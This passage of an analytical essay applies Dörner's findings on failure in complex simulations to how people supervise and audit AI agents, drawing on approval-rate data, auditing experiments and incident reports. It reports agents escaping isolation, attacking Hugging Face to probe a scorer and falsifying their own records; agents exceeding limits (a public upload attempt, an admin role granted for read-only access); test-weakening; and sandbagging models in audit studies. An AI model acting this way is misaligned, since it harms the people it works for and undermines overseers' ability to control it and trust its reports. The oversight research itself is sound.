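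Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. If so, these users are doing the opposite of ballistic action. But the rates don't show how closely anybody watches. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. An agent that doesn't have to ask may also do more in each turn. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. The new user would interrupt once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 222, so the experienced user would interrupt slightly less often per action. The experienced users are also the ones who kept using the product, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

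Anthropic found a similar contrast in its customers' agents. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. This explanation is simpler than encapsulation, in which people look after the easy work and neglect the hard. The data also can't show whether any one person chose easy work over hard, because they consist of separate actions by many customers' agents.

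By August 2026 Anthropic was arguing that approval prompts did not work well. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of requests for permission, though they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests are for harmless, routine commands. To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic had a research vendor run sessions with 1,053 paid software testers. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

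The company published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers probably take more care at work. That does not explain the decline over a session, which could partly reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions. The most likely cause is that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Even with the automated check, 110 of the dangerous commands, about one in ten, got past both the tester and the check.

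People look more diligent in records of ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, and in another 45.7 percent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure afterwards. Pushback this frequent shows that they were looking at the results. But the logs include only the faults that developers noticed, and developers who volunteer their logs may be more careful than most.

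In 41 percent of the sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code the developer kept. This code introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves. Developers kept a larger share of the agent's work in these sessions (65 percent) than in sessions where they wrote some of the code (56 percent). Baumann and colleagues point out that developers may have kept more because the work was better or because they checked it less. The security results make the second explanation more plausible, although the projects may also have differed.

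In OpenAI's figures, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures show how often a researcher could have left an agent alone, but not whether the researcher knew when. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Thematic vagabonding could occur in that situation, but a count of running agents doesn't show how researchers chose between them.

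### A verdict on each pattern for operators

For each pattern, the table covers whether the conditions that produced it in the simulations are present in AI operations, whether there is a documented case, and whether ordinary engineering practice would block it. Confidence is high when documented cases match the simulations, medium when the evidence from one of the two is weak or missing, and low when the verdict is mostly inference.

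| Pattern | Conditions present? | Documented case? | Does ordinary practice block it? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglecting side effects | Yes | Yes: Google's penalty, the GPT-4o update | Only for effects that somebody tests for | Expect it | High |
| Ballistic action | Yes, for small changes | No clear one | Mostly, for major releases | Rare in major releases, likely in small changes | Medium |
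| Thematic vagabonding | Yes, with several agents | No, only hints | Partly, through task lists | Plausible for individuals, less so for teams | Low |
| Encapsulation | Yes | No | Partly, through alarms | Possible | Low |
| Overcorrection | Yes, where results arrive slowly | One doubtful case: Grok | Partly, but quick changes also make it easier | Expect it where changes outpace measurement | Medium |
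| Failing to form and test hypotheses | Yes | No clear one | Mostly, for faults that people can reproduce | Less common than in Lohhausen | Medium |

*Neglecting side effects* is the pattern that most clearly recurs, because it happened at companies with capable staff and good tools. The maintenance problems that developers reported suggest that it also happens in everyday work. Tests can hide the problem, because a program can pass every test while becoming harder for anyone to change.

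*Ballistic action*, which means acting without checking the results afterward, differs from careless approval. A developer who approves a command without reading it but then examines the result has still checked, though late. Companies that release a new model usually watch what it does, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but small changes are more likely to escape attention. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let certain commands through without asking, and that many of these rules in effect allowed any command. Someone who writes such a rule to get rid of a prompt has little reason to think about it again once the prompt stops appearing. Nobody has reported how many users ever review their rules.

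It is uncertain whether *thematic vagabonding and encapsulation* recur, because no study has followed what happens to the jobs that operators turn away from. The experiment on developers with parallel agents measured whether people felt they were switching without progress, not what happened to the jobs they left. In a company, a task list with a named owner for each job can keep an abandoned job from being forgotten, but it does less to stop people from picking whichever job looks worst or easiest. Alarms can draw an encapsulated operator's attention to trouble elsewhere if somebody has set one for that kind of trouble.

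*Overcorrection* has the best laboratory evidence of these patterns, but the evidence from AI companies is only weak. Rollback limits the harm from too strong a change, but operators who can undo anything in minutes may also make new changes before they have seen the effect of the last one. Not every reversal is a sign of overcorrection. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with many more restrictions. The shutdown gave its staff time to prepare the new arrangement.

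*Failing to form and test hypotheses* should be less of a problem for operators, because they can often repeat an event that a mayor saw once. Repetition could help explain the rise in OpenAI's success rate. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so, as The Rundown AI notes, both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of the easier tasks and 10 percent of the harder ones. If researchers increase the share of easier tasks from 26 to 72 percent, overall success rises from 23 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. The example is extreme, and better models almost certainly account for much of the real rise. An operator can find out how much by giving the March and October agents the same tasks. Anthropic's engineers were similarly careful with their overlapping faults in 2025.

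Questions about people are harder to test this way. OpenAI could not repeat the first week of GPT-5's release with users who had never heard of GPT-4o to see how much of the anger was about tone. For such questions, an operator is in nearly the same position as Lohhausen's mayor and has to rely on predictions made beforehand.

### A trained team is not a lone student

A sceptic could accept the comparison so far and still doubt that we can learn much about a modern AI company from studies of students in the 1970s. Each student governed Lohhausen alone, with no experience of it and only one attempt. An AI company has specialists who have released many models. They test a change on a few users, compare the results with other users', and restore the old version if something goes wrong. One person's loss of confidence matters less because a colleague can take over. In the simulations, people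 with relevant knowledge often did better, and spending ten minutes warning participants about errors seemed to help. The sceptic would conclude that the patterns describe beginners without tools, and that better tools and training have largely solved the problem.

Much of this is right, which is why the table gives a more optimistic picture of hypotheses and major releases than Dörner's results alone would suggest. But the point about teams is weaker than it looks, because the people who drilled the wells, forgot the eating campaign and misjudged the nut chocolate were all working in teams. Discussion helps only if somebody in the team has a different idea, and team members often read the same reports.

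Experience and knowledge of the risks don't guarantee attention either. *The supervision paradox* quotes a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that experts and novices alike check an automated system too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users could both hear about more problems and approve more. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also gave approval without close review more often than others did.

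The main weakness of the objection is that operators with these tools still have to decide what to measure. OpenAI had such tools when it released the GPT-4o update, but the results it used to decide on the release did not include a test for flattery. Users soon complained. A less noticeable fault might have remained for months because nobody would have known of a reason to restore the old version, even though it was available.

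People who run large operations face this choice every day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers publish how well they oversee their own agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026. The company's agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automated system blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

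People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. No company could employ enough people to read them all, so some selection is unavoidable. But whoever designs the ranking decides which problems people will see. If the ranking detects attempts to delete data well but misleading research results poorly, reviewers may conclude that deletion is the main danger. Lohhausen mayors who looked only at the swimming pool had a similar problem, though they could ask about the rest of the town. Reading a small random sample as well would help, because it would include some transcripts that ranked low.

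### Errors that the catalogue misses

Some of the most important mistakes in running AI operations, such as trusting a fluent report, have no close counterpart among Dörner's patterns. Dörner's participants misread figures, ignored them or never asked for them, but they had no reason to suspect the experimenter of making them up. An operator who asks for a report, reads "all tests pass" and perhaps even checks the result against the goal would look conscientious by Dörner's list, even if the report were false. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 percent of developers found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The remedy is to check something other than the report, for instance by running the tests oneself.

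Habit causes a different kind of error. The paid testers who approved dangerous commands had answered the same kind of question dozens of times, and the answer had nearly always been yes. They were not overwhelmed by a strange and complicated system. Lohhausen was a poor place to observe this error because a mayor made relatively few decisions, most of them different. The remedy is also different. Asking for approval less often, and only for actions that could do real harm, might help people take the requests seriously, whereas giving more information on each request would probably make things worse.

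Operators can also leave choices to an agent without realising it. When a mayor in Lohhausen fixed a wage at 1,800 marks, the experimenter entered that figure, whereas an agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that an agent's actions can drift away from what the user wanted. Because agents work fast and across several systems, a small mistake can then spread. In an example from the work of Anthropic's own staff, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Whoever requested the upload had presumably not thought to forbid this, because a human colleague would have known not to do it.

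In another case, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The error would have been easy to miss, because a check that the person could read the billing data would have passed. To catch it, the operator would have had to ask what else the role allowed. That is a question about side effects, although in this case they are powers that nobody has used yet.

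The evidence is mixed on whether agents stop and ask when they are unsure. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that agents in the sessions they studied rarely asked. Even frequent questions would not be enough, because an agent can ask about a trivial detail and then make a serious decision without mentioning it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. An operator can have software enforce this check-in, so that it does not depend on the agent's judgment.

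## Which patterns recur when people audit AI operations

An operator who misjudges a chatbot usually finds out because users complain or the figures change, but an auditor who overlooks the same fault may never learn of it. Auditors read a sample of the records, run some tests and write a report. They usually can't change anything in the operation, and they are often working on something else by the time the consequences appear.

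Auditors do get some feedback, but they hear more about false accusations than about missed faults. A wrongly accused team will object, but nobody objects to a clean report until something breaks. Suppose an auditor clears 100 projects, five of them have serious faults, and one of the five causes an accident. The auditor learns of only that one mistake, so 99 of the 100 judgements seem right when only 95 were.

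Auditing is easier than governing Lohhausen in one respect. Records usually stay the same while an auditor reads them, so the auditor doesn't have to deal with spreading problems or wait for delayed effects. The main remaining difficulty is hidden information, so the failure patterns should differ from those in Lohhausen.

### What each pattern turns into

The table infers each pattern's likely form from the differences between the two jobs. It does not come from watching auditors.

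| Pattern | Likely form in an audit |
|---|---|
| Neglecting side effects | Recommending a remedy without asking what else it will change |
| Ballistic action | Never finding out whether a recommendation worked |
| Thematic vagabonding | Reading whichever records look most alarming, with no plan for the rest |
| Encapsulation | Checking thoroughly what is easy to check |
| Overcorrection | Recommending more of a remedy that is already taking effect |
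| Failing to form and test hypotheses | Reporting the first explanation that fits the sample |

Auditors can overcorrect only through their recommendations, but they can easily do so when they rely on old records. If an auditor studies August's records and reports in November, the operator may have already fixed the problem in September. The auditor's recommendation would then add a second remedy to the first, much as the person with the thermometer ordered more cooling when cooling was already on its way.

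Encapsulation is tempting because some checks give clear answers quickly. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether every agent had permission for the commands it ran, but may need a week to judge whether an agent's research supports its conclusions, and may still be uncertain at the end.

Weak hypotheses are probably the greatest risk for auditors. An operator with a wrong explanation can try a measure and see it fail, but an auditor puts the explanation in a report and other people act on it.

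### A model with a secret

The best-known test of auditors used a model with a hidden objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

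Four teams looked for worrying behaviour and its causes without knowing how the model had been trained. The three teams that had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) all found the objective behind the behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes two prompting techniques from the experiment. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may bring out things it has learned to hide as an assistant. The other drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text.

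To identify the model's objective, an auditor had to notice its odd habits and also explain them by hypothesizing that the model was trying to please reward models. This hypothesis can be tested because it predicts that the model will exploit errors that its training never rewarded.

The result is encouraging, but access may not fully explain it, because only one team had limited access and its members may have differed in other ways. The teams also had no honest models to examine, so the result doesn't show how often they would wrongly accuse one.

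Sheshadri and colleagues later tested an AI auditor on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the auditor, sometimes because it failed to form a hypothesis from that evidence. When given summaries of another automated audit, it recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. People may react differently to extra material, but both human and AI auditors can collect a lot of evidence without understanding what it means.

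### Honest models that look suspicious

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including honest models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them harmless but distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

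After 160 hours of work in total, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Accusing all five would also have gotten two right, and accusing none would have gotten three right.

Taylor and colleagues say the first result came about because the auditors relied too much on reading transcripts and trying prompts, which made the honest models' odd habits look suspicious. Training a model on a single correct answer worked better. It restored the sandbaggers' full performance, although it sometimes improved honest models too. The auditors' first methods were familiar and easy to apply, so relying on them may be a case of encapsulation. But the auditors also probed the models' internal activity, which gave false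 alarms too. With one team and five models, the experiment can't show how common the mistake is.

### Sabotaged research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with human auditors. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated most of them with deliberate flaws that changed the main conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged projects. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes of working time for each. They had the research records and two audits written by an AI model, and they could use AI assistants and run experiments.

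The auditors could barely tell sabotaged projects from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of each kind, the sabotaged project received the higher suspicion about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 27 of 155 opportunities, or 17 percent, and partly identified it in another 14.

One project had six planted flaws, three of them major. After half an hour, all five auditors had identified the same major flaw, a learning rate that was too low, so the model changed too little at each training step. An hour later, none had identified either of the other two major flaws. The researcher had accidentally drawn attention to the learning rate by running a comparison late in the project, and the AI-written audits had included it.

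This looks like encapsulation, since the auditors had found something definite and had an hour left, but the other flaws may have been harder to see. One was a narrow choice of test cases, which an honest researcher might also make to save time. The auditors recorded how they spent each half hour, so their notes could show whether they kept working on the learning rate or looked elsewhere and found nothing.

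False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where sabotage is presumably rarer. The auditors thought sabotage more likely than not in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, auditors with the same error rates would flag about 55 of them and about 3,400 honest projects.

Surprise is also a poor guide to which results need investigating. Researchers predicted the results of six of the projects in advance, and only about 40 percent of their predictions were fully correct. An auditor who investigates every unexpected result will therefore investigate a lot of sound research.

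Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors an advantage that real ones seldom have by telling them after each audit whether the project had been sabotaged and how. But real auditors could get more practice than the participants, who each did at most ten audits, and a real saboteur might not already know the honest result. Auditors with more research experience might also do better.

The best AI auditors probably did better than the people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 percent of the flaws, although it could not run experiments. But 13 of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any auditor, human or AI.

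### Answer keys or the scorer?

Unlike in these experiments, nobody knew the right answer when METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a program through a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. In July about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

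Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she and her colleagues came to think most of the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored. When she began the work, she had believed they were trying to get the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

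The order of events in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the strongest evidence for this. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and one had confirmed the method on a real flag. This was more than two days before the main attack, so they had no need to steal flags. But they had read the paper about the test and believed a scorer would check their records to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. That belief gave them good reason to find out how the check worked, although OpenAI did not run one.

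An agent with the flag might still have wanted a worked solution to copy, so that its record would look legitimate. METR notes that many agents were very confident their tasks were impossible, so they had little hope of finding a genuine solution. That makes the scoring explanation more likely, though not for every agent.

The agents' written reasoning is not decisive evidence of why they joined. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. By that classification, at least 86 had both motives, so these counts do little to show which motive mattered more. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, about 60 percent wanted to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 percent wanted solutions or records. These two categories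 also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt can show how it was scored. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

Many agents also had no clear plan. The model labelled 44 of the 100 as exploring opportunistically and 21 as helping other agents. It is reasonable to say that the group mainly wanted to understand the scoring, but some agents may have joined because others were doing it and something useful might turn up.

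Researchers could test the scoring explanation better by repeating the exercise in a secure copy of the environment and telling half the agents, truthfully, that only the flag counts. If the explanation is right, those agents should mostly submit the flag and not try to break in anywhere. METR could not run this experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from research use. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents, ideally through independent researchers.

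The investigators were more systematic about their sample. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. They reported this gap, and OpenAI supplied a broader set. With about 1,300 transcripts, they took a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

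They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, but only after searching specifically for tampering. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, so auditors can't always assume that records are unaltered.

The investigation's main weakness was its dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the material and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. Agents running on the same model made up about 5 percent of those in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, readers objected to this dependence, to the narrow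 period and list of questions the investigation covered, and to OpenAI's power to redact the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's remedies, so the investigators could not check whether they worked.

### An audit plan

Suppose a company's coding agents have passed far more of their tests since September, and two auditors have two weeks to find out why. They begin by writing down rival explanations and what each predicts:

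| Explanation | What the auditors should find |
|---|---|
| The agents write better code | They do better than before on equally hard jobs, using the original tests |
| The agents weaken tests that they fail | Some of the new code fails the original tests |
| The agents get easier jobs | They do no better than before on equally hard jobs |

More than one explanation may be true, so the auditors make all the comparisons even if the first one turns up something. They also read some of the records before opening any AI-written audit. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites similar proposals for people who work with AI, which are to give them arguments for alternatives and to delay showing them the AI's judgement. There is little evidence that this helps auditors. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had to write down up to five specific guesses every half hour and still missed most of the flaws. The study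 had no group without this requirement, so the guesses may have helped a little.

Next, the auditors make a coverage list. Five teams use the agents, and the auditors draw 24 random jobs from each team's work since September and another 24 from before. If agents weakened the tests in 5 percent of recent jobs on every team, the 120 recent jobs would almost certainly include an example. If only one team had the problem at that rate, there would be a 29 percent chance that its 24 recent jobs included no example. Drawing about 60 from each team would reduce that chance to 5 percent. Alarming jobs that the auditors find in other ways go on a separate list, so that they don't replace the random ones. METR's message check is good evidence for this step, since it revealed a gap that the investigators then got OpenAI to fill.

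Each theme gets half a day. The auditors then write down whether to continue, stop or return later, and ask whether the results would be sound if the company repaired everything they had found so far. In the project with the low learning rate, that question might have led someone to look at the test cases. Evidence for the time limit itself is weak. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had a checkpoint every half hour, but the checkpoints did not lead those five to the other major flaws. A strict limit can also cut off a promising lead, so the auditors keep two days in reserve.

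The recommendation that the two auditors work separately before they compare notes has better support. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, a single audit scored 22 percent on average and the best answers from two audits scored 34 percent, with half credit for partly identified flaws. The gain depends on somebody recognising which diagnosis is correct when the two reports disagree.

If the auditors find that agents have been weakening tests, they might recommend blocking agents from editing them. Before doing so, they ask what the company has changed since the sampled jobs, in case it has already fixed the problem. They also write down what they expect, for example that the share of jobs with weakened tests will fall from 5 percent to nearly zero within a month, and set a date to check. The check should include tests the agents have never seen, because an agent that can't change a test may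 write code that passes only that test. The auditing experiments provide no evidence for follow-up checks, since they ended when the auditors handed in their answers. The evidence comes from the simulations, where people who never checked the effects of a measure could not learn from it.

Finally, the company could add ten jobs with known faults to the sample without telling the auditors which ones they are. If the auditors found only four, they would have reason to think they were missing other faults too. Ten is too few for a precise estimate, and planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the test would give the auditors some of the feedback their work normally lacks.
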